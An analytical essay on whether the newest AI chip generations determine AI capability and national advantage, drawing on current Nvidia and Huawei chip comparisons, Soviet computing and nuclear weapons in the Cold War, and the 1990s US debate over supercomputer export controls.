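# Whether Hardware Generations Determine AI Capability and the Balance of Power

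## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers need these chips both to produce a model (training) and to run the finished model for users (inference). "Compute" means the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chips of a stated type. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of AI chips and replaces its chip family with a faster one about every two years. Blackwell replaced Hopper, which began shipping in 2022, and Rubin is now replacing Blackwell. The United States government uses export controls, which require a licence to sell a technology abroad, to limit which of these chips Chinese companies can buy.

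Many officials, analysts and AI companies expect the country with the newest chips to build the best AI, and the country with the best AI to gain the upper hand over its rivals. Much of the argument about chip controls rests on these expectations. Evidence on both comes from older contests, such as the Cold War rivalry in supercomputers and the 1991 Gulf War, and from the chip restrictions and drone warfare of the 2020s.

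### Strong and weak forms

In its strong form, the forecast is that the newest hardware generation decides who comes out ahead. *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, an opinion article in The American Conservative (November 2025), comes close to this. It supports keeping Blackwell chips from China because "geopolitical power will be increasingly well-proxied by the global distribution of AI compute". Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability", where the frontier is the best capability any model has reached at a given date. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a critic of the export controls, traces the reasoning to a comparison with the atomic bomb, in which the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would hold supreme power over the world.

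The weak form treats hardware as one large input among several. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes AI chips as the most important physical input to training and running AI systems. On this view, skilled researchers and better methods can also matter a great deal. Hardly anyone disputes the weak form, but it settles little without an estimate of how large the hardware input is.

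Several writers take positions between the two. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that American dominance rests on data centres, cloud services, servers and undersea cables as well as on chips and models. Hsu argues in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that denying China individual chips matters less strategically than it once did. Rostoum herself warns that a country without reliable power for its data centres will see its advantage erode whatever chips it has. She therefore treats the whole system that produces compute as the binding constraint, and a new family of chips is only one part of that system. Evidence can show that compute matters a great deal without proving the strong form of the claim about generations.

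### Two claims that need separate evidence

The forecast joins two claims:

- **The capability claim:** the side with the newer hardware generation will have the more capable AI.
- **The strategic claim:** the side with the more capable AI will gain a decisive military, political or economic advantage.

Writers often state the strategic claim without arguing for it. The Fulcrum's *Overbroad AI Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* opens by asserting that the winner of the AI race "will hold decisive military and economic advantages". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, makes both claims but concedes that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in model intelligence.

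An invented example shows how the capability claim can be true while the strategic claim is false. Northland has Rubin chips, and its best model can handle 90 per cent of tasks in military supply planning. Southland has only Hopper chips, and its model can handle 70 per cent. Northland's officers distrust the software and keep many of their records on paper, so the army uses the model in a tenth of its depots. Southland has reorganised its supply service around its weaker model and uses it in half of its depots. If every depot has the same workload, AI does 9 per cent of the supply planning in Northland (0.9 × 0.1) and 35 per cent in Southland (0.7 × 0.5). A newer chip would hardly help Northland, since even a perfect model would raise that share only to 10 per cent.

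The strategic claim can fail for other reasons. Both models may already be good enough for the task that matters, so the better one gives no extra advantage, or the weaker side may catch up before the stronger side uses its lead. Evidence could also support the strategic claim but count against the capability claim, for example if better researchers enabled a country to build the best AI on older chips and the country then used it to win a decisive advantage.

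### What a hardware generation consists of

A hardware generation is a family of chips and systems that replaces the one before it, with more speed, memory or linking capacity per chip. Changes between generations can come from any of four sources.

The manufacturing process determines how densely a factory can pack transistors, the switches that do the calculating. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. The industry labels manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser processes.

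Chip design covers how the maker arranges those transistors and how many pieces of silicon go into one package. A single piece of silicon, or die, cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI's study of the Chinese chip designer Huawei. Designers who want more computing power per chip therefore put several dies side by side, as Blackwell does with two large ones.

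Memory holds the model and its working data. Both its size and its bandwidth matter. Epoch AI defines bandwidth as the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its computing units. When a model writes a reply, the chip has to read the model's stored numbers repeatedly, and slow memory leaves the computing units idle.

Links let many chips work on one model. A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links so fast that they can run a model almost as a single chip. NVIDIA puts 72 Blackwell chips in one such domain, compared with eight in a standard server of H100s, the main Hopper chip.

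The table below compares the three generations on each of these points. The arithmetic and link speeds for Blackwell and Rubin, and the memory figures for Rubin, are NVIDIA's own. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the memory figures for the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, and GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* gives the H100's link speed.

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin |
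|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 4 nm class | 4 nm class | 3 nm class |
| 32-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 67 | 80 | 130 |
| Fast AI arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | about 2,000, 8-bit | 10,000, 4-bit | 35,000 in training and 50,000 in inference, 4-bit |
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
| Link speed per chip (terabytes per second) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
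| Chips in one scale-up domain | 8 | 72 | 72 |

The Institute for Progress points out that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are made with the same class of manufacturing process. Most of Blackwell's improvement must therefore have come from design, memory and the links between chips, and a country that cannot make denser transistors can still make progress in those three areas. Huawei has done so with links. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips in one domain, compared with Nvidia's 72, though each chip is weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI regards this as arguably the area where Huawei is most competitive.

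The size of a generational step also depends heavily on what is measured. Between Blackwell and Rubin, the speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose by a little over 60 per cent, while Nvidia's headline figure for inference rose fivefold. That figure counts operations on 4-bit numbers, which are much less precise, and developers have to make sure that their models still work well with them. The row for fast AI arithmetic also overstates the step from Hopper to Blackwell, because the format changes from 8-bit to 4-bit between the columns.

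Measures of whole systems vary just as much. NVIDIA projects that Blackwell racks will train one very large model four times as fast as the same number of H100s, and run it thirty times as fast. According to The American Conservative, a single B200 has about 2.5 times the training throughput of the H200, an improved Hopper chip. These comparisons differ and need not conflict, but a forecast that assumes a thirtyfold gain per generation will look very different from one that assumes a gain of 2.5 times.

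### The quality of chips and their number

Total compute is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on technology policy, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the total is what matters, and that within limits a developer can reach the same total with more chips of a worse kind. Forecasts often blur chip quality and quantity. For example, a writer will describe China's shortage of compute, which reflects both, and then draw a conclusion about the newest generation of chips, which concerns only quality.

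Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 allow a rough comparison of how much Huawei trails Nvidia in chip quality and in chip numbers. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, with the average Huawei chip having about a seventh of the performance of the average Nvidia chip on paper. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, roughly 25 times as much. Huawei would reach only about a seventh of Nvidia's output if it made as many chips without improving them, and about a quarter if it matched Nvidia's quality without making more chips. Both shortfalls are therefore large, but the one in quality is larger. These estimates cover one year's production and leave out foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle.

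The quality and number of a single company's chips can also grow at different speeds. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the compute in those shipments doubled, so the average chip must have been about a fifth more powerful. For growth in training compute over a longer period, IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that attributes about 40 per cent to larger numbers of chips, 33 per cent to longer training runs and about 27 per cent to better chips. On this estimate, better chips contributed least, though they may also have encouraged developers to buy more chips.

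Developers can make up for much of the disadvantage of older chips by using more of them. As of December 2025, according to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in the world still ran mainly on Hopper chips. IFP also estimates that a developer could match the performance of top clusters with these older chips by spending about 50 per cent more on training. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) paper that supports strict controls, also bases its argument on the number of chips. It warns that exporting three million H200s, an older-generation chip, would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

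Using more chips can compensate for lower quality only up to a point. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and as their number grows, each one spends more of its time waiting for data. More chips also need more electricity and buildings. If the gap in quality is large enough, money cannot make up for it, and how large that gap must be is an empirical question.

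### Accounts that give the weight to something else

Scholars of war and technology have offered four explanations that compete with the hardware forecast. They overlap, and all are consistent with the view that equipment matters.

*Force employment* is the political scientist Stephen Biddle's term for how an army uses its soldiers and weapons in battle. Biddle argues that troops can survive against better weapons if they use cover, disperse and coordinate their movement with supporting fire, and that troops who do none of this lose even with good weapons.

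*Doctrine* means an armed force's settled ideas about how to fight, which shape its training, units and purchases. Two armies with similar tanks will get different results if one spreads them out to support infantry and the other masses them for a breakthrough. An army that gets new hardware but has an unsuitable doctrine will mostly use it to do the old job a little faster.

*Adoption capacity* is an organisation's ability to adopt an innovation at all. Michael Horowitz looks at how much money an innovation takes and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states. If an innovation is cheap but disrupts careers and units, it favours forces that can reorganise.

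*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to users throughout an economy, along with the skills and organisational changes needed to use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, discusses it in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves over decades and finds uses in most sectors, as electricity did. He found that electrification took decades to transform armed forces, and that it mattered more for communication, transport and logistics than for eye-catching weapons. He adds that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate even though China has strong cloud companies, so a country can be good at producing a technology but slow to use it.

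Ding and those who hold the strategic claim disagree mainly about how quickly AI will be put to use. Anthropic expects a government to field new military AI capabilities within weeks. If that is right, a one-year lead could be decisive, but if diffusion takes ten years or more, a rival has time to catch up before the leader benefits. Ding allows that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it begins to speed up its own development. In response, he cites an OpenAI team that built a product entirely with AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up that code. This is weak evidence for either side, since the team had three engineers and the tools keep improving. Export policy involves the same disagreement about timing. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) ties the case for strict controls to how near superintelligence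 is.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every case, whether it concerns chips, tanks or drones:

1. Did the side with older hardware fall short in capability?
2. Did that shortfall change the outcome?
3. Would swapping the hardware, or swapping the organisation, have changed the outcome more?
4. Was the prediction made beforehand?

Testing whether hardware generations determine capability requires a measure that does not count hardware, such as a model's results on a set of problems or a weapon's range and reliability. Measuring capability in FLOP assumes the claim is true, because FLOP counts the computation that the hardware performs.

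A test of whether a shortfall was decisive has to specify the outcome. A lead of several months in model quality might change which company wins a contract but have no effect on a war. "Decisive" should mean that the result would have been different if the two sides had been equal in capability.

The swap is a thought experiment, illustrated here with two invented countries. If Northland and Southland exchange chips, and their models trade places accordingly, AI does 7 per cent of Northland's supply planning instead of 9. If they keep their chips but exchange their ways of organising supply, Northland's figure rises from 9 per cent to 45. Organisation matters far more in this example because of the numbers chosen for it. Real cases don't provide such exact figures, and the best substitutes are simulations of a battle with one factor changed, or episodes in which units with the same equipment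 performed very differently.

Predictions deserve more weight than explanations made afterward, because anyone can explain a result once it is known. *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (Xu, 2024), published in October 2024, is a good example of a forecast that events can contradict, because it names the year in its title and ties the forecast to Blackwell. Forecasts are harder to assess when their dates change. Ding complains that the head of Anthropic, writing in January 2025, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the company's 2026 paper put it in 2028.

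### How much a single case can prove

If the newest hardware is *necessary* for frontier AI, nobody reaches the frontier without it, so a single frontier model trained on an older generation would refute the claim. If it is *sufficient*, everyone who has it reaches the frontier whatever else is true, so a single developer that has it and still lags behind would refute the claim. The strong form usually requires at least one of these to hold. Anthropic's statement that talent, data and better algorithms are irrelevant where compute is insufficient is a claim of necessity. But it concerns the amount of compute, which a large stock of older chips might provide.

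The weak form of the hardware claim is that hardware makes an outcome more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Most causes in history are like this. Dry weather, for example, makes forest fires more likely, but some forests burn in wet years and many dry years pass without a fire. No single case can therefore refute the weak claim, and the useful question is how much difference hardware made compared with everything else.

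A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the result, and so makes the two look more closely connected than they are. Wealth is the obvious one here. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. But American developers also have far more revenue and investment than Chinese ones, and that money pays for researchers as well as chips. The American lead in models is therefore not enough to show how much of it the chips produced. Export controls help somewhat, because the government, rather than a company's budget, then determines which chips the company can get. They are still a poor experiment, since companies respond by stockpiling chips, smuggling them and looking for more efficient methods.

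Memory also biases the evidence, because people remember the atomic bomb and the machine gun but forget the many advances that gave their owners little lasting advantage. Someone who starts from famous victories and looks for the technology behind them will nearly always find one. It is safer to start from gaps in hardware and ask what followed, including cases where the gap made little difference. Even so, seven cases are too few to show how often a lead in hardware brings an advantage.

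Cases also differ in how severely they test a theory. A *hard case* is one where the theory ought to fail, so success there counts strongly in its favour. A war between infantry armies with cheap equipment would be a hard case for the hardware claim, because many things other than processors affect the result. An easy case is one where the theory ought to succeed, so failure there counts strongly against it. Designing a nuclear weapon without test explosions is an easy case because it depends heavily on computer simulation, which ought to give the side with faster machines a clear advantage. If the side with slower machines built comparable weapons anyway, the capability claim would be in doubt even where conditions most favour it.

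## Soviet weapons and American supercomputers, from the 1950s to the 1990s

Nuclear weapons designers were among the first users of electronic computers. The first large job on ENIAC, an American machine completed in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Designers need to know how a shock wave will compress the nuclear material and how much of it will react before the bomb blows itself apart. The equations are too laborious to solve by hand except in simplified form.

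The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, more than two years before its first electronic computer entered regular service. Spies had supplied details of the American plutonium bomb, and teams using mechanical calculators did much of the arithmetic. The copied design is weak evidence of what a country can develop on inferior computers. The next four decades are a better test, because Soviet laboratories designed their own weapons while the gap in computers grew.

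### How the Soviet Union fell behind

Soviet engineers built capable computers of their own in the 1950s and 1960s. The best known, the BESM-6, came from Sergei Lebedev's Institute for Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow and carried out about a million operations per second. The fastest American computer of the mid-1960s, the CDC 6600, was about three times as fast and reached customers roughly three years earlier. Soviet factories made the BESM-6 from the late 1960s until 1987.

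Ordinary computing gave Soviet industry more trouble. Its factories made several families of machines that could not run one another's programs, so users had to rewrite much of their software for each family. IBM had dealt with the same problem through the System/360, a range of small and large computers that ran the same programs, which it announced in 1964. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet leadership decided to work with its Eastern European allies to copy the System/360, in a series known as Ryad. Lebedev opposed the plan. A country that copies finished products starts years behind the original maker, which is already working on the replacement.

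The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment since released, describes copying as a low-risk decision because it saved much of the cost of research and most of the cost of writing software. By 1984 the Soviet bloc was using most of the system programs that IBM had released before 1978. But copying also brought the delay that Lebedev's side had expected, as both the first and second Ryad series reached customers seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated.

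The decision to copy cannot explain the whole lag, because Lebedev's old institute kept designing its own large computers and these fell behind too. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had built between five and ten of the institute's Elbrus computers a year since 1979, while Cray Research, the leading American maker of supercomputers, had delivered an average of seven a year. But the Elbrus-1 was much slower than a Cray. It could in principle combine ten processors, and a Soviet brochure listed that version's speed as 12 million operations per second, which the CIA thought optimistic. One informant knew of only one Elbrus-1 with more than one processor. The Cray-1, first delivered in 1976, could exceed 100 million operations per second.

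The agency estimated the American lead by comparing when equivalent civilian products first reached customers in each country. The supercomputer figure below is based on its judgement that the Soviet Union would not have a supercomputer before 1985.

| Technology | American lead in the mid-1980s |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
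| Mainframes (large general-purpose computers) | 7 to 8 years |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

Dates of first delivery understate the gap for a country that can make a few good machines but not many. The CIA thought that accounting for the quantity and quality of production would add several years to most of these figures, and about four years to the figure for mainframes. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller. The American company DEC had installed almost 100,000 of its PDP-11 minicomputers by the end of 1981. Soviet officials had hoped to make 1,000 machines a year in the series that included their copies of the PDP-11. Low output also slowed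 improvement, because manufacturers find out sooner which steps ruin chips when they make them in huge numbers.

### Why the gap persisted

Most of the reasons the CIA gave for the Soviet lag in computing concerned organisation. Central planners could not respond quickly when a design or production method changed, so new machines often lacked critical parts. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about one another's work, so they duplicated it. Factories put quotas ahead of quality, and managers gained little by taking a risk on something new. Engineers sometimes had to rework a finished design because the factory could not make it. Officials also feared that widespread computers would weaken the state's control over information. The lag also helped to sustain itself, because Soviet engineers lacked the computer-aided design tools that Western engineers used to develop the next generation.

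New equipment achieved little at a factory in Yerevan that the Soviet Union bought complete from a Japanese company. The factory made plated-wire memory, a magnetic type that suits military computers because it withstands radiation. The Japanese company handed over the factory in 1976 and stopped making this kind of memory itself that year. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese machinery.

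The purchase came close to a real swap of hardware, in which the Soviet side received modern machinery, kept its own suppliers, and lost nearly all of the benefit. But this was only one factory, and the CIA also thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how from abroad could narrow particular gaps for a time.

The agency believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for "high-priority, low-volume" military and civilian projects, but that everyone else, including the Eastern European allies, would have to wait. Even the priority projects might run short of programmers, because too few experienced ones had clearance for secret work.

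### Nuclear weapons and missiles

Nuclear weapons were the clearest example of a high-priority project that needed only a few good computers. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States. By the 1970s the two countries had reached rough parity in long-range nuclear forces, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 set a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each. The Soviet Union reached this parity with mainframes seven or eight years behind American ones and without a modern supercomputer.

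Soviet weapons mathematicians believed that better methods had made up for slow machines. Their view appears in *High-Performance Computing*, a paper that two American computer specialists and three Russians (Goodman, Levin and colleagues) wrote after the Soviet collapse. One of the Russians, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the laboratory that designed the first Soviet bombs. According to the paper, the Soviet chip industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors when Western microprocessors had over a million. Designers tried to recover some speed by running many slow processors in parallel, as Huawei does today with its large groups of weaker AI chips. Users put great effort into mathematical models, algorithms and system software.

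A simplified example shows how much computation a better model can save. Suppose a designer divides the space around a bomb into 100 steps in each direction. A full three-dimensional model then has a million cells (100 × 100 × 100). If the bomb is a perfect sphere, every direction from the centre looks the same, so the designer needs only the 100 cells along one radius. That cuts the number of cells by a factor of 10,000. By comparison, the Cray-1 at its peak was about 160 times as fast as a BESM-6. But the simpler model cannot show what happens when the explosion is lopsided. American designers could also take the same shortcuts and use their extra speed for finer detail.

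The Russian authors considered such efforts very successful for high-priority work, but they were judging their own profession. Goodman and colleagues attribute the opinion only to the Russian side and add that little about these methods had reached Western journals. Nobody has published a comparison of Soviet and American teams solving the same weapons problem on their own machines.

Test explosions were another substitute for computing. A designer who can detonate a prototype finds out whether a crude calculation was good enough, and the Soviet Union carried out 715 nuclear tests. In 1998 the American Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, studied how much fast computers would help other nuclear programmes. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), summarises the results. The study found that the benefit depended on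 how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether good test data were available. China would gain most, especially under a ban on testing. Russia would gain less because it had tested so much, and a new nuclear state could design simple bombs on personal computers.

Soviet nuclear parity therefore shows what a country could do with slow computers and plenty of tests. Without tests, simulation has to replace much of the missing evidence, so faster computers become more valuable. Russian behaviour after the last Soviet test, in 1990, fits this account. After the United States relaxed its export rules in 1996, Arzamas-16, Sofronov's laboratory, obtained American computers illegally. According to GAO, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts, one for each computer, and paid an $8.5 million fine.

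Soviet engineers also compensated for unreliable computers on board their missiles. The CIA reports that each intercontinental missile carried three computers doing the same job, so that if one failed the others could take over. Individual computers did fail in test flights, but the agency knew of no flight that failed because of the computer system as a whole. American Minuteman and MX missiles relied on a single computer. The extra computers made Soviet missiles heavier and more expensive, but a large missile programme could absorb both penalties.

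Larger warheads could make up for less accurate guidance. A warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, varies roughly as Y^(2/3) ÷ E², where Y is the explosive yield and E is the typical miss distance. If the error doubles, the yield has to rise eightfold to compensate, because 8^(2/3) = 4 = 2². Soviet missiles generally carried larger warheads than American ones, which could offset some of their inaccuracy. This is impractical with conventional weapons, because by the same rule a half-tonne bomb with twice the error would have to become a four-tonne bomb, and few aircraft could carry many of those.

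### What the lag cost elsewhere

Bomb designers can let a slow computer run for a week, but a missile defence system has only minutes to track incoming warheads, separate them from decoys and aim its interceptors. Command networks that combine reports from many sensors face a similar limit. The CIA expected the Soviet lag in computing to do the most damage in these two fields. It thought with "reasonable confidence" that the lag had delayed, weakened or prevented some Soviet systems, although it admitted this was speculation. But better computers did not give the United States a decisive advantage in missile defence. The two governments restricted such systems by treaty in 1972, and the United States never fielded the large shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983.

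Soviet designers tended to avoid complicated weapons that performed many tasks and depended on computers. The CIA suspected that this was partly because their cautious design style didn't require much computing, and partly because they knew what Soviet computers could do and kept their plans modest. If the lag in computing discouraged designers from even proposing a weapon, no record of delays or failures would reveal it, so the absence of failed projects is poor evidence that the lag was harmless.

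Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, believed that American electronics were becoming a serious threat. In a newspaper interview in May 1984, he warned that accurate long-range conventional weapons, linked to automated reconnaissance, were approaching nuclear weapons in their effect. The American journalist Leslie Gelb recalled Ogarkov telling him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms for a generation or two, because modern arms depended on computers and his own ministry did not have one in every office. Gelb published this in 1992, after the Soviet collapse, so the 1984 interview is firmer evidence of what Ogarkov thought at the time. Neither statement proves that he was right, and the precision weapons he feared were not used on a large scale until the Gulf War of 1991.

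Ogarkov complained to Gelb that few Soviets had a computer at all, a problem that a better supercomputer at Arzamas-16 would not have solved. He thought catching up would require an economic revolution. He was therefore closer to the scholars who stress diffusion than to those who expect the country with the fastest machine to win.

In the Soviet civilian economy, the CIA expected the shortage of computers to seriously hinder industrial modernisation and growth. But central planning slowed both the computer industry and the industries that would have used the computers, so the effect of the shortage itself is hard to isolate. More computers in the same factories might have changed little if managers still pursued quotas.

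In 1985 the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would fall further behind in computing throughout the 1980s. It gave about even odds of a major Soviet breakthrough in a field such as optical computing, which could have offset some of the shortfall. No such breakthrough rescued the industry. In 1998 an American official told GAO that Russia had never built a computer rated above 2,000 on the scale then used for export controls, when American companies were selling machines rated above 20,000. The CIA's forecast about computers was sound, but it did not cover the outcome of the Cold War.

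### The Stanford test for export controls

With the Cold War over, the United States had to decide which computers it should still keep from Russia, China and other countries. The Commerce and Defense Departments asked researchers at Stanford University to examine the question. The result was Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995). A second study followed three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). Both test whether controls on powerful computers rest on sound assumptions, which the authors call basic premises:

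1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and nobody can solve them without such machines except in a severely degraded form.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue these or similar problems.
3. High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

A control works only if all three conditions hold. Denying another country a machine that is essential for an important calculation achieves nothing if that country lacks the scientists to use it or can easily buy the same performance elsewhere.

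The studies and the regulations rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating came from a formula applied to the hardware. Today's controls on AI chips similarly use theoretical performance. GAO points out that a higher rating means more raw power but does not measure a computer's actual speed on a particular job. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor rated about 408 MTOPS.

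Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart worked out which computers the government could no longer control and compared them with the machines that American national security programmes used. An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose that anyone can buy a computer of up to 5,000 MTOPS, and that a country wants to run three programs:

- A radar program needs 3,000 MTOPS. Export controls cannot stop the country from running it.
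- An aircraft design program takes one day at 20,000 MTOPS and four days at 5,000. Controls cost the country three days.
- A missile-tracking program needs 20,000 MTOPS to produce an answer before the missile arrives. Controls on machines above 5,000 MTOPS can prevent it altogether, provided that the country cannot get round them.

Only missile tracking strongly supports export controls, and only if the country has the missiles, sensors and programmers to use the results. Weather forecasts gradually lose quality as computing power falls. In 1999, a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, which investigated transfers of American technology to China, noted that a workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a typical global weather model with 75-mile resolution. Typical tactical models, at 30-mile resolution, needed more than 10,000 MTOPS.

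In 1995, according to GAO, the Stanford researchers concluded that computers between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available and impossible to control, and that this level would rise to 7,000 by 1997. They also found that many American national security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. A threshold of 7,000 could therefore protect some important uses without futilely trying to control less powerful computers.

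The government used these results in January 1996, when it removed the licence requirement for most exports of computers up to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers. Until 1994 it had counted any computer of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer, and that year it raised the threshold to 1,500.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 countries) | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
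| 2 (106 countries) | South Korea, Latin America, Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 (50 countries) | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | From 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for all users |
| 4 (7 countries) | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Almost total ban |

The number of export licences for these computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a customer in China or Russia was civilian. Congress partly reversed this in a law for fiscal year 1998, which required companies to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country and gave officials ten days to object.

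### Clusters of ordinary machines

Export controls were easiest to enforce when supercomputers contained rare, specially designed processors, but during the 1990s manufacturers increasingly built them from the same processors as desktop computers. Goodman and colleagues had already described the same problem for the transputer, a British microprocessor with built-in links to its neighbours. The manufacturer had made over a million transputers, and a customer could connect several hundred into one powerful machine. Since the links were part of the chip, an exporter could hardly disable them. Meanwhile, IBM was advertising that a cluster of its ordinary RS/6000 workstations had replaced a Cray supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

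Five Pentium II computers had a combined theoretical performance of more than 2,000 MTOPS. The Cox Committee described a more serious example, a cluster called Avalon that staff at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, built in four days in April 1998 from 70 commercially available processors. It cost 150,000 dollars and was rated at 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the level at which any buyer in China or Russia needed a licence.

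Such ratings exaggerate what a cluster can do, because its processors often have to wait for data. According to the committee's technical appendix, a well-tuned program could reach 80 to 90 per cent of a Cray's theoretical speed, but programs on parallel machines typically reached only 10 to 20 per cent. At those rates, Avalon would have delivered about 4,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, and a Cray C90 rated at 21,000 about 17,000 to 19,000. But the C90 cost around 30 million dollars, 200 times as much as Avalon. A government that could divide its problem into independent parts therefore had little need for a Cray.

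Software was the other obstacle, and skilled programmers could matter more than the processors, which anyone could buy. Goodman and colleagues warned that a large parallel machine was all but useless without programs to manage its processors and move data between them. They noted that Intel had spent hundreds of person-years writing such programs for its own systems, and they thought this software could still be controlled reasonably well. Industry and government experts who met in 1997 judged that a hostile state would need several years to write the software for a large improvised network, and that some problems would never run well on one.

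By 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Homer considered controls on hardware "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for powerful computers but had growing difficulty naming any that strongly satisfied all three premises. When the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's export control agency, released the study, it said the researchers' 1995 forecast had proved correct. According to the bureau, they had predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. GAO found that the figure in the original study was 7,000 MTOPS, a much harder target to reach.

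A later government review, available from the Bureau of Industry and Security, found that widely available systems had exceeded the 1995 control levels. The definition of a high-performance computer also changed, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as one. Specialists still disagreed about how far clusters could replace traditional supercomputers. In 2001, Games asked in *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements* whether national security work still needed traditional supercomputers or whether machines with ordinary microprocessors were adequate.

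### The objections in Congress

GAO accepted that computers were advancing rapidly but found two faults in the study behind the 1996 decision. First, the researchers had called computers below certain performance levels uncontrollable without measuring how hard they were to control. They listed six relevant factors, such as a machine's size, its price and the number sold, but gave only vague limits for them. For example, they put the number of units at which tracking became difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Second, they argued that effective control would cost too much but did not calculate the cost.

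The researchers had also failed to assess how countries such as China could use the machines, although the government had asked them to. They had examined only American uses. Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect enough data on other countries, and the study recommended that it do so. The researchers had examined two of the three premises, that the problems existed and that controls could work, but had largely assumed the third, that other countries were able to pursue the problems. The administration raised the thresholds without doing its own threat analysis. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military users when the researchers considered anything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

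The Commerce Department replied that many military programs ran well enough on computers that nobody could control, and that powerful computers alone would not improve a country's military industry. It did not consider computers a "choke point" for military production. GAO asked for the research behind these statements and received only the Stanford study. GAO also pointed out that the Defense Department, in its own list of critical technologies, treated high-performance computing as essential to modern warfare. The Defense Department said it had considered the security risks in 1995 and used sources besides the study, but it provided no new documents to show how.

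Much of the dispute about availability was over what the word meant. GAO asked whether China or Russia could buy comparable machines without restriction from suppliers outside the United States. It concluded that above 2,000 MTOPS they generally could not, because American companies dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. Commerce called this a Cold War test and counted availability from any source, including used or diverted American machines. Both could be right, because machines made only by American companies may still be impossible to track once thousands have been sold. GAO fairly complained that nobody had counted how many machines leaked, but this did not show that the number was small.

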